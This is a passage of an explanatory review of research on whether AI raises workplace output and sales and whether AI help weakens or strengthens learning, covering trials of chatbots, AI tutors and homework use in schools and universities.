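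He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and could have been due to chance. This weaker result fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found among programmers working on mature projects.

### When employers count AI use instead of results

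Some employers set targets for AI use, which is even further from finished work than lines of code. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant for searching its technical documents and customer records. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It gave employees a warning the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failures.

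The rule did get people to try the assistant, and 31.2% of employees used it for the first time in the following month. But many then did just enough to comply. Among those who used it at all, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, with a rush at the end of each month. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31% were exact repeats or had nothing to do with work. A manager who saw only the totals would have greatly overestimated how much the staff relied on the assistant.

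After three months, headquarters cut the target to 100. Some branches applied the new target at once, some later, and 15 kept the old one for the rest of the year, so the researchers could compare them. The lower target reduced queries by 29 per employee per month, or 30% of the average, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. Useful queries hardly changed. Monthly sales rose by 7% among the more than 500 sales employees with individual records.

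Gong and colleagues suggest that sales staff had more time for useful work once they no longer had to invent queries. But at two minutes each, 26 fewer pointless queries save less than an hour a month, which seems too little to raise sales by 7%. Sales staff may have wasted more time than the average employee, or pressure to meet the target may have distracted them in other ways. The branches that acted quickly may also have had better managers, although sales had followed similar trends in both groups before the change. The evidence that staff invented queries is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change raised sales. Neither result shows whether the assistant helped anyone sell more.

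### Uses of AI that raised sales

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did measure AI's effect on sales, using experiments on seven uses of AI that a large international online shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. For each use, the platform randomly chose which customers or products got the AI version and kept prices and everything else the same. The samples ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

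The effects varied widely. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before they bought raised sales by up to 16.3%. Better interpretation of search requests and AI-written product descriptions mostly added 2–3%, and the researchers detected no effect in advertising. They lacked detailed sales data for two of the seven uses. One helped sellers contest customers' refund demands and raised the success rate by 15%. The other translated live chats and raised customers' reported satisfaction by 5.2%. The four uses that increased sales were together worth about $5 per customer a year. More people bought something, but the average purchase was no larger. Customers did not return more products or give lower ratings, so the AI does not seem to have led them to buy things they regretted.

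Fang and colleagues argue that the size of the gain depended on what AI replaced. Customers in the chatbot's comparison group had no live help before buying, whereas in search AI improved on a system that already worked well. The chatbot's gain was probably also larger because no human step came between its answer and the customer's decision, so there was no later stage where the gain could shrink. The bottleneck view is consistent with this result, but it does not hold for AI in general.

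The experiments show that AI can increase a company's sales, but they don't show that its employees produce more per hour. Some of the added sales may have come from competitors, who can adopt the same tools. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that competition could offset the gains in the long run. One of the researchers worked for the platform, and two others consulted for it during the project.

### A delay or a lasting limit?

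Some researchers who find small effects on final output think these effects could grow. Humlum and Vestergaard compare the present with the early years of computers, when companies spent heavily on training and reorganisation long before output rose. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and finished software to narrow as AI takes over later stages. In an article on their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), MIT Sloan advises managers to look for practical uses of AI tools in the meantime.

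The two groups that studied programmers disagree about what makes the gains grow. Demirer and colleagues saw output jump among early users of Claude Code after a stronger model came out in November 2025, and they credit better models more than practice. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's use of AI, and that AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any new model. But by then only a few dozen developers still worked without AI, so the study could have missed a real effect of new models. A company can wait for the gains if they come from better models, but waiting achieves little if they come from practice and reorganisation.

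Longer trials that randomise whole teams or firms could settle the matter. When only scattered individuals get AI, as in the Copilot trial, they cannot redesign meetings or approvals that involve everyone else. A company could give AI to randomly chosen teams, including the people who review, test and approve the work. If teams share reviewers, one team's extra output could delay the work of the teams it is compared with, so the trial would have to randomise whole departments or firms. The trial should also last well over a year, since the company that doubled its pull requests took ten months to do so. Researchers would have to measure what customers receive and use, the hours of everyone involved and the cost of the AI. If the teams with AI were still writing twice as much code after two years but delivering hardly more working software, the bottleneck would look lasting. If deliveries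 had caught up, the small effects so far would look like a delay.

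## The case that AI help weakens learning

A support agent's work gives a customer an answer, but nobody else needs the answers to a pupil's algebra homework, and her teacher probably has them already. The homework is useful only if it changes what the pupil can do. Supporters of this view therefore think that a tool can make schoolwork faster and more accurate and still defeat its purpose.

People who think AI help weakens learning argue that people learn by working through difficulty. A learner recalls a method, tries it, sees that it fails and looks for another. Education researchers call this productive struggle when the problem is hard but within the learner's reach. A well-timed hint can keep the learner going, but a finished answer removes the need to search for a method.

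Older tools left more of the thinking to students. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) point out that a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and judge whether the result makes sense. A student who pastes a word problem into a chatbot and copies the answer does neither. They call this cognitive surrender, a term from Shaw and Nave, and distinguish it from offloading a narrow task such as multiplication. If they are right, AI should improve students' work while they use it but worsen the work they later do without it.

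### A mathematics trial in a Turkish high school

The best-known evidence is a trial by Bastani and colleagues, first published in 2024 as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. In autumn 2023, they ran four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11. The sessions covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each one, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem tested the same idea as a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

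The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three groups and treated them differently only during the practice period. The control group had textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had laptops with a chat window connected to GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The window looked the same in both groups, but the researchers had given the model different hidden instructions for each group.

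The plain chatbot received the practice problem and instructions to tutor the student and follow the student's requests carefully. A student who asked for the answer usually got it. The hint-giving tutor also received the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Its instructions were to ask what the student had already tried, start with as little information as possible, and never give the full solution. One problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor was supposed to ask a student who had made no progress what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn a student who thought the slope was 2 that the equation was not yet in the form that shows the slope.

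During practice, the control group earned 28% of the available marks. Pupils with the plain chatbot earned about 14 percentage points more, a relative gain of 48%, and those with the tutor earned 36 points more, a relative gain of 127%. In the exam, the control group earned 32%. Pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot earned 5.4 percentage points less, a relative loss of 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The harm is fairly certain, but the 95% confidence interval implied by the standard error is wide, running from a relative loss of 3% to one of 30%.

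Pupils who had used the tutor did about as well in the exam as the control group. The estimated difference was 0.4 points, with an interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. The safeguards removed the harm but did not raise exam marks, even though practice marks had more than doubled. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*) that they had tested a single tool with fairly simple instructions, and that a better tutor might do more.

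The tutor had the correct solutions as well as orders to withhold them. The plain chatbot had neither, so it might have done harm by teaching pupils wrong methods. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But two findings suggest that pupils copied its answers without following them. They did no worse in the exam on problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning. They also lost about as many practice marks to its arithmetic slips, which high-school pupils should be able to spot, as to its errors of reasoning.

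The chat records are consistent with these results. Pupils with the plain chatbot most often asked for the answer, while those with the tutor wrote more messages and increasingly tried out their own answers. Neither group judged its own learning well. The plain-chatbot pupils did not think they had learned less, and the tutor pupils thought they had done better in the exam than they had.

### Giving up sooner

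In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in adults after much shorter exposure. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments, each lasting about 13 to 15 minutes. Two used fraction problems, from sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. The third used practice questions on reading for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Participants read two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other text.

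A random half or so of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar during the first part. In the fraction experiments it already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough. People with AI solved more problems than the comparison group and skipped fewer. Then the sidebar disappeared, and everyone did three last problems alone:

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI | Difference in solving, in standard deviations |
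|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying answers. This rule and the attention checks together removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had AI. It was the largest experiment, and its effect was less than half the size of the first one's. The difference in skipping between its two groups could easily be due to chance.

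Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so giving up accounts for some of the worse results. But even if people would have solved every additional problem they skipped, that would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment, and the rest comes from wrong answers.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. This fits the idea that the harm comes from skipping the work, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, against 77% in the comparison group. Both groups had worked on fractions without AI, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more determined from the start, although the short test had found no significant difference.

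### When learners decide how much help to take

In *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani tested whether people who want to learn limit their own use of AI. They ran a 12-week trial with chess-club members. According to Glessmer's *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (2026), there were 216 participants, about half aged 18 or younger and all with at least a year of prior training.

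Everyone trained against a chess program set to their own level. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups, according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. At critical positions, the program alerted both groups that a best move existed, without showing it. After the player moved, the program confirmed the choice or showed and explained the better move. One group also had a button that showed the best move at any time.

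In *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*, an article for INSEAD Knowledge, Poulidis writes that players who could press a button for AI help improved by 30%, while players without the button improved by 64%. Those with the button played better training games at first, but the other group had caught up by the end. Players with the button asked for about five moves a game in the first week and 11 by the twelfth, although many knew that this was bad for them. Asking for help harmed learning mainly in positions that players could have worked out with some effort, as the idea of productive struggle predicts. It did little damage in very easy or very hard positions. More motivated players lost less, but skilled players overused the button as much as beginners did.

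Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made success less satisfying. Less practice probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If improvement were proportional to games completed, 24% fewer games would have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, still far above 30%.

The trial shows that players learned less when they got help on demand than when the program chose the moments. It does not show that AI is worse than no AI, because nobody was randomly assigned to train without AI alerts. According to Glessmer, both groups improved more than players who had not joined the programme, but this comparison is weak because those players were not chosen at random.

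*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) did include a group without AI. Its 124 participants, all with university degrees, used logical clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, spent 20 minutes in one of three randomly assigned conditions, and then worked alone again. One group had no AI. The other two could ask an AI, which was always right, for the position of one object. Solving a puzzle earned one point, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

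Between the first and last phases, people without AI sped up by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order fits the view that AI help weakens learning, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the cheap-help and no-AI groups was statistically significant only under a lenient test. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-help group took 112 seconds a puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group. About 40% of those who could ask for help never did, which would have diluted any effect.

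Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for this, the number of requests made no clear difference. This comparison, like the one involving people who asked for hints about fractions, was not randomised, but it suggests that counting how often students open a chatbot is a poor way to estimate how much they fail to learn.

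### Ordinary students over several years

In these trials, researchers set up the tools and lessons. Rismanchian and colleagues instead examined records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require reading a plot and moving parts of it on the screen. Changes in teaching or in the students themselves should affect work on both kinds of problem, while AI should mainly affect work on the word problems.

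A study used 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025 to track how long students spent on word problems relative to graph problems. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, this relative study time fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high-school students and 9% among middle-school students. It hardly changed among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use chatbots alone.

To check whether students had simply become more efficient, Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 12.2 million answers from ALEKS tests that colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. When students took the test unsupervised, their time on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems. It did not fall when they were supervised, which is hard to explain without AI or some other forbidden help.

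The evidence on learning is much thinner. Students usually take a first placement test unsupervised, practise on the platform and then take a second. The program chooses most questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only the one in 30 that it adds at random. That left 6,698 answers from supervised tests. On these tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. On unsupervised tests, the same relative odds rose by 85%.

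A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer means a smaller fall in the percentage of correct answers. A student who gets 80% of problems right has odds of 4 to 1. Cutting these by a quarter gives 3 to 1, or 75% right. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the 25% figure with a drop from about 80% to 60%, but that drop would cut the odds by more than 60%.

The records don't show who used AI, and the data on study time and test results come from different students, so nobody can trace a particular student from copied homework to a failed question. Students could also do worse because they used AI to cheat on the first test. ALEKS would then credit them with skills they lack and might not offer the practice they need, so they would know less at the second test even if they did all their practice honestly. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

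*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed individual pupils in Chinese secondary schools, combining a survey of 26,811 pupils in one county with 30 months of homework and exam records. Reported AI use rose from almost nothing to around 80% over this period. The study used difference-in-differences to compare pupils who took up AI with those who never did. After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher and an average assignment took them 45 minutes instead of 64, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Pupils who had used AI for two years or more scored 18% lower in the college entrance exam and 24% lower in the high school entrance exam.

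Strömberg and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the 81% of established users who finished their homework faster than almost anyone could without AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam results. The harm can also take time to build up. In the county's exams it was small in the first month, perhaps because pupils had to work out how to use general chatbots for homework, whereas the Turkish pupils found each problem already loaded.

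These effects are large enough to call for caution. The 20% fall in average exam scores equals 1.4 standard deviations. Averaging marks across subjects inflates that figure because it narrows the spread between pupils, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 standard deviations, about four times the loss in the Turkish trial. Yet AI saved pupils only two to three hours in a study week of over 40, as PPC Land notes in *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*. The researchers infer that pupils also relied on AI for other work and paid less attention in class.

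Some pupils may also have turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, and would have done worse anyway. Exam scores had followed almost the same path in both groups beforehand, which is evidence against a slow decline but not against a sudden one. Pupils who reported five or more hours of AI use a week lost about 30%, against 5% for those who reported less than an hour. That pattern would appear whether AI did the damage or the least interested pupils used it most. Pupils also reported their own starting dates, although teachers had told them to check when they had registered. The study makes it likely that copying homework harms learning over the years, but the trials are a better guide to how much.

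### Less learning or less effort?

Riva and colleagues caution that a poor result just after AI is taken away may reflect lost motivation as well as lost learning. Working alone may also feel slow and tiresome in contrast to working with AI. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar, that people who have seen AI solve problems in seconds may expect every problem to take seconds. This contrast effect might be gone by the next morning, whereas a pupil who never learned to divide fractions would still be unable to do it a month later.

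The experiments by Liu and colleagues cannot separate these explanations. Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and they lost access to the AI without warning. A commenter on Glessmer's post objects that people who take online studies for a living had good reason to hurry and little reason to start thinking hard once the tool was gone. The participants were also adults who had been taught fractions at school. In the second experiment, the solve rate of those who mainly asked for answers was 11 percentage points lower at the end than in the initial test, while the comparison group's rate stayed level. A few minutes with a chatbot can hardly have erased their knowledge of fractions. They more likely lost concentration or motivation, or missed the benefit of warming up.

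Rewarding good results is one way to reduce the role of motivation. Wu and colleagues paid people for every puzzle they solved alone, and the group with cheap help was still slower. The Turkish pupils' exam marks counted towards their grades, and the Chinese pupils' entrance exam can determine which university they attend. Low stakes can't explain why these pupils did worse, although they may still have been discouraged.

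Testing for a contrast effect requires a comparison group that loses something equally helpful. In their last two experiments, Liu and colleagues also gave the comparison group a sidebar and removed it at the same moment. But it contained only solutions that people had already seen or general test-taking tips, so they would hardly have missed it. The Turkish trial happened to provide a better test. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor had even higher practice scores than those with the plain chatbot and lost their AI at the same time, yet their exam results did not fall. Losing a useful tool is therefore not enough to cause the drop. However, the tutor had made them work, so the exam may have felt like less of a change. A cleaner experiment would let people use AI for reading comprehension questions and then test them on fractions. If they still gave up sooner than others, missed practice with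 fractions could not be the reason.

Brain recordings have not settled the matter either. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded 54 people writing essays, using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble recalling what they had written. When some of them wrote without it in a later session, their brain activity did not fully return to normal. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) argues that the sample was too small for so many comparisons, especially in that last session, and notes that the original paper reports one result in opposite directions in two places. Weaker brain activity is also to be expected while software does the writing, and is not in itself a sign of lost learning.

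Delaying the test is the most direct way to rule out a passing mood as the cause of lower scores. The gap between the groups of chess players persisted for weeks after training ended, according to *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*, an article from Knowledge at Wharton. In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave a surprise test to students who had studied a topic 45 days earlier, either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The ChatGPT group remembered less, as Dolan (2026) reports in *ChatGPT acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests*. Contrast and momentary frustration are unlikely to last that long, so AI can reduce learning itself. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial, the undergraduates with access to AI were still ahead a week later.

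## The case that AI can teach when it explains instead of answering

Private tutoring is one of the most effective ways to teach, but it costs too much for most schools. A good tutor finds out where a pupil went wrong, explains the point another way and checks whether the explanation worked. Optimists about AI in education think a chatbot can now do much of this for anyone, at any hour. They accept that people who copy AI's answers learn less, as the Turkish pupils did, but think people who use it for explanations and feedback can learn more than they would without it.

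Contractor and Reyes put this reasoning into a simple model of a student who has to write an essay on a new topic. She learns from both reading and writing. If AI explains what she reads, she learns more from each minute of reading. If AI writes the essay, her own work no longer improves it, so she has less reason to read or write and learns less. Many students use AI in both ways, so it can increase or reduce how much they learn overall.

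### An ordinary chatbot and an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes tested ordinary ChatGPT, without special teaching instructions, at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. In supervised computer rooms, 211 students studied blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Most knew little about their topic and answered only 30% of the questions on a first test correctly. Two rooms ran at the same time, and the researchers randomly chose which one could use AI. Everyone had an introductory text of about 1,300 words, access to the web, and up to 35 minutes to study and write an essay. They then took a short test without help. A week later, they took a longer test and wrote another essay, again without help. They had not been told to expect this follow-up, and almost nobody had looked anything up in between.

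Students without AI got 56% of the first test right and 50% of the second. Students with access scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on the first and 0.21 higher on the second. The standard errors imply confidence intervals of 0.04 to 0.53 for the first test and about −0.01 to 0.44 for the second, so the lasting gain is less certain. The session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, so access to AI increased learning by roughly a quarter.

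Some of the gain on the first test came from cheating. Students with access to AI were more likely to look things up during the test, which was against the rules for everyone. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the gain. Without the students who later admitted to cheating, the effect falls to 0.15 standard deviations. In the second session, supervisors caught nobody cheating and nobody admitted to it, so the later result does not have this problem.

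Both groups studied for about 33 minutes but divided the time differently. Students without AI said they spent 53% of it writing and 44% reading and searching for information. Access to AI lowered the writing share by 5.3 percentage points and raised the reading and searching share by 4.4. This shift of less than two minutes can hardly explain the whole gain. If the model is right, students with AI gained mainly because they learned more from each minute of reading.

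The fixed session may have favoured AI, because students had to stay for most of an hour and gained little by finishing early. At home, people often use AI to save time, as the Chinese pupils did with their homework. Contractor and Reyes show that students can learn more with AI in the same amount of study time, but they don't conclude that its widespread use will raise learning overall.

### Asking for explanations or having AI write

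A research assistant read the students' ChatGPT conversations and sorted the users by what they had asked for. The table compares each group with all the students who had no access, in standard deviations:

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | Test at once | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with understanding or feedback | 46 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
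| Both kinds of use | 20 | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| Having it do the writing | 7 | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

As the model predicts, students who had ChatGPT write their essays handed in by far the best ones but had lost their lead when tested a week later, while those who asked it for explanations gained little on their essays but were still somewhat ahead on the test.

But the experiment randomly assigned only access to AI, and the students chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic. The group that had AI do the writing had only seven members, and its results on the later test and essay could easily be due to chance. The sorting is uncertain too. When Contractor and Reyes had a language model sort the same conversations, it put 18 students in that group.

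Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting found a similar split among German university students learning to program in Python. Students who replaced part of their study with AI, for example by having it solve exercises, covered more topics but understood each one less well. Those who added AI to their own study, for example by asking for explanations, understood the topics better but did not cover more of them. Again, the students chose how to use the tool. Contractor and Reyes estimated the effects on a later test without AI, across all students with ChatGPT, at 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations in the two laboratory experiments. Neither effect was statistically significant. In the first experiment, a technical restriction accidentally stopped students from copying and pasting, which may have affected how they used ChatGPT.

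Better evidence comes from experiments that give everyone the same AI but steer a randomly chosen part of the group towards learning with it. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Hou and colleagues reported the largest effect, among 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Students who used AI as they liked scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those with lecture slides, while those who followed a structured series of prompts scored 0.86 higher. In three other experiments, steering raised later scores by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations. These were the Turkish trial, with its hint-giving tutor, and two that used written advice and compulsory note-taking.

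In the remaining two experiments, steering did not improve learning. Bassner and colleagues gave programming students in Munich either a tutor designed to guide them or ordinary ChatGPT. Both groups did better on the exercise than students without AI, but neither learned more. Franco and colleagues had students in Nottingham study Esperanto and advised some of them on how to learn with ChatGPT. These students pasted in fewer questions, but their exam scores did not improve. Steering often works, but giving instructions to students or a chatbot is not always enough.

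An AI tutor can also hold back too much. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students that compared kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told directly what to improve had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who were only prompted to reflect on it. Novices often did not know what to do with such prompts. In a study by Fischer and colleagues, students in Berlin read economics texts with or without an AI tutor. Those who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with the textbook alone. Those who had to read for ten minutes before using the tutor scored only 0.13 higher than the textbook group, a difference that could be due to chance. Making students wait for an explanation did not help in this study, though productive struggle may help some learners.

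### Tutors with teaching built in

Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), a university news article, describes a crossover trial by the physics teachers Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller. In autumn 2023, 194 students in their physics course for life scientists took two lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, one group had a lesson in class while the other worked through a similar lesson at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped in the second week, so every student took both kinds of lesson.

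The students took a test before and after each lesson. They averaged 4.4 points after the AI lesson and 3.6 after the class. Their scores rose about twice as much with the AI lesson, which implies they started at about 2.8. They also said they felt more engaged and motivated during it. Riva and colleagues add that the AI lesson took less time.

Kestin and Miller's tutor used one of OpenAI's GPT models, but the teachers planned how students would learn from it instead of leaving students to work that out. They used their knowledge of physics and teaching to write detailed instructions for each lesson, which they refined in advance. The instructions covered the tutor's manner and feedback, and a list of activities led students through the lesson. Miller stressed that this preparation was meant to keep the lessons accurate and well structured.

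The class was a demanding comparison, because students worked in groups with an instructor instead of just listening to a lecture, and the teachers had improved the course over many years. But the AI lesson also differed from the class in that students took it at home and at their own pace. Miller thinks its main advantage was that it suited both students who knew some of the material and those who did not. A carefully written home lesson without AI might have provided some of the same benefit. Tests on single lessons also can't show whether the students would have done better in the final exam.

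Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British mathematics platform, compared AI with human tutors more directly in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five schools. When a pupil got the first question on a topic wrong, the platform offered help and then asked the question again. For 91 pupils, chosen at random, the help was always a short written hint about the likely mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. Their chats were randomly assigned either to a person writing alone or to a person who checked and corrected messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching.

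The platform gave the model the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it. The model's instructions were to ask questions that would help the pupil find the mistake, without revealing the answer. The results, adjusted for pupils' earlier performance, were:

| Help after a mistake | Same question right on second try | First question on the next topic right |
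|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a human supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

The second column shows how well tutors helped pupils correct a mistake. The third is closer to a test of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question alone. They did 5.5 percentage points better on that question after a session with LearnLM than after one with a human tutor, but the interval runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. LearnLM's 10-point advantage over written hints is much more certain. Pupils in the tutoring group had sessions with both LearnLM and human tutors, so the trial cannot show what months of AI tutoring alone would do.

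The study also did not test AI without supervision. The tutors sent 76% of the AI's drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, and a later check found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. When tutors changed a draft, it was most often because of pacing, as the model tended to keep asking questions after pupils had understood the point or lost patience. These changes may have kept some pupils from giving up. *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026), a news report in Tes, covers a study with a less favourable result, in which an AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback.

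### Larger trials in schools

Until recently there was little good evidence from ordinary schools. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues reviewed more than 800 papers for *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) and found only 20 with strong causal evidence, none of them on pupils in American schools. They concluded that tools with built-in teaching rules were more promising than general chatbots, but effects on work done without AI were mixed. The November update, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), covers 52 papers with strong causal evidence, including five new ones on pupils in American schools.

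*Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports one of the largest new trials, which Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. A random half of the classes used Guided Learning, a teaching mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. They then scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the other classes (uncertainty interval 0.03 to 0.49) on a test that an outside company designed. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

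Only 5% of the pupils' conversations with Gemini focused on getting direct answers, and Gemini gave a direct solution in about 2% of its messages. But teachers also played a large part. They set a goal for each lesson, wrote the first prompts, had pupils work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. According to the trial's public registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), the same teachers taught both the AI classes and the comparison classes, so better teachers in the AI classes can't explain the gain. Pair work and more carefully planned lessons could explain some of it. The LearnLM team credits the whole approach rather than Gemini alone.

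Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, an AI mathematics tutor used through WhatsApp, with about 1,000 pupils in 11 schools in Ghana. Those with the tutor used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months, and their scores rose by 0.37 standard deviations more than those of the comparison group. The sessions came on top of normal lessons, however, so some of the gain may have come from the extra hour of mathematics a week rather than from the tutor.

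Results from Tennessee were much weaker. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online learning platform Khan Academy. The researchers had it set up to coach pupils instead of giving answers. Pupils used the platform in daily remedial mathematics sessions and gained only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as from Khan Academy practice without AI.

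The tutor is unlikely to have helped pupils who did not write to it. Nearly all of them tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were just answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In the Harvard course and the Sierra Leone classrooms, by contrast, the AI was part of the lesson. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that giving pupils access to a tutor is not enough, and that schools have to get them to use it.

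Offering students AI can make them participate less in a course. Nie and colleagues gave a random subset of the 5,831 students in an online coding course access to GPT-4. Those who used it seem to have done better in the exam, but the offer lowered the share of students who took the exam, as well as other kinds of participation. A study that measured only exam marks would have missed this harm. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports a similar contrast between two more recent studies by one researcher. In one, a little mathematics practice with AI may have helped struggling middle-school pupils. In the other, an AI assistant reduced college students' engagement and hurt their grades.

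### How the comparison group changes the result

The trials also disagree because their comparison groups did very different things:

| AI group | Comparison group | Difference for the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Middlebury students with ChatGPT | Same time and text, with the web but no AI | 0.28 standard deviations at once, 0.21 a week later |
| Harvard students with the physics tutor | Class with an instructor and group work | About twice the gain |
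| British pupils with supervised LearnLM | Written hints | 10 percentage points on the next topic |
| British pupils with supervised LearnLM | Human tutors | 5.5 percentage points, possibly chance |
| Classes in Sierra Leone with Gemini | Ordinary lessons from the same teachers | 0.26 standard deviations |
| Pupils in Ghana with Rori | Ordinary lessons, without the extra hour | 0.37 standard deviations |
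| Turkish pupils with the hint-giving tutor | Textbook and notes | No clear difference |
| Turkish pupils with the hint-giving tutor | Plain chatbot | 0.18 standard deviations |

The choice of comparison can turn a gain into a loss. British pupils who had human tutors got 60.7% of the next topic's first questions right, which was 4.5 percentage points higher than with written hints but 5.5 points lower than with supervised LearnLM. An AI tutor could likewise do better than written hints and worse than a good teacher, and a news report on either comparison alone would mislead readers about the tutor.

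The Turkish trial supports different arguments about AI tutors, depending on the comparison. Pupils learned more with the hint-giving tutor than with the plain chatbot, which supports the claim that good design improves learning, but they learned no more than pupils with a textbook. The first comparison helps a school choose which kind of AI to use if pupils will use AI anyway, while the second helps it decide whether to introduce AI at all.

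Some studies compare two forms of AI help, so they don't measure the value of AI in either sense. Contractor and Reyes mention one by Chung and colleagues in a high-school programming course, where both groups had an AI tutor but only one group's tutor adapted the order and difficulty of exercises to each student. Any difference between the groups comes from that adaptation. The chess trial also compared two ways of giving AI help.

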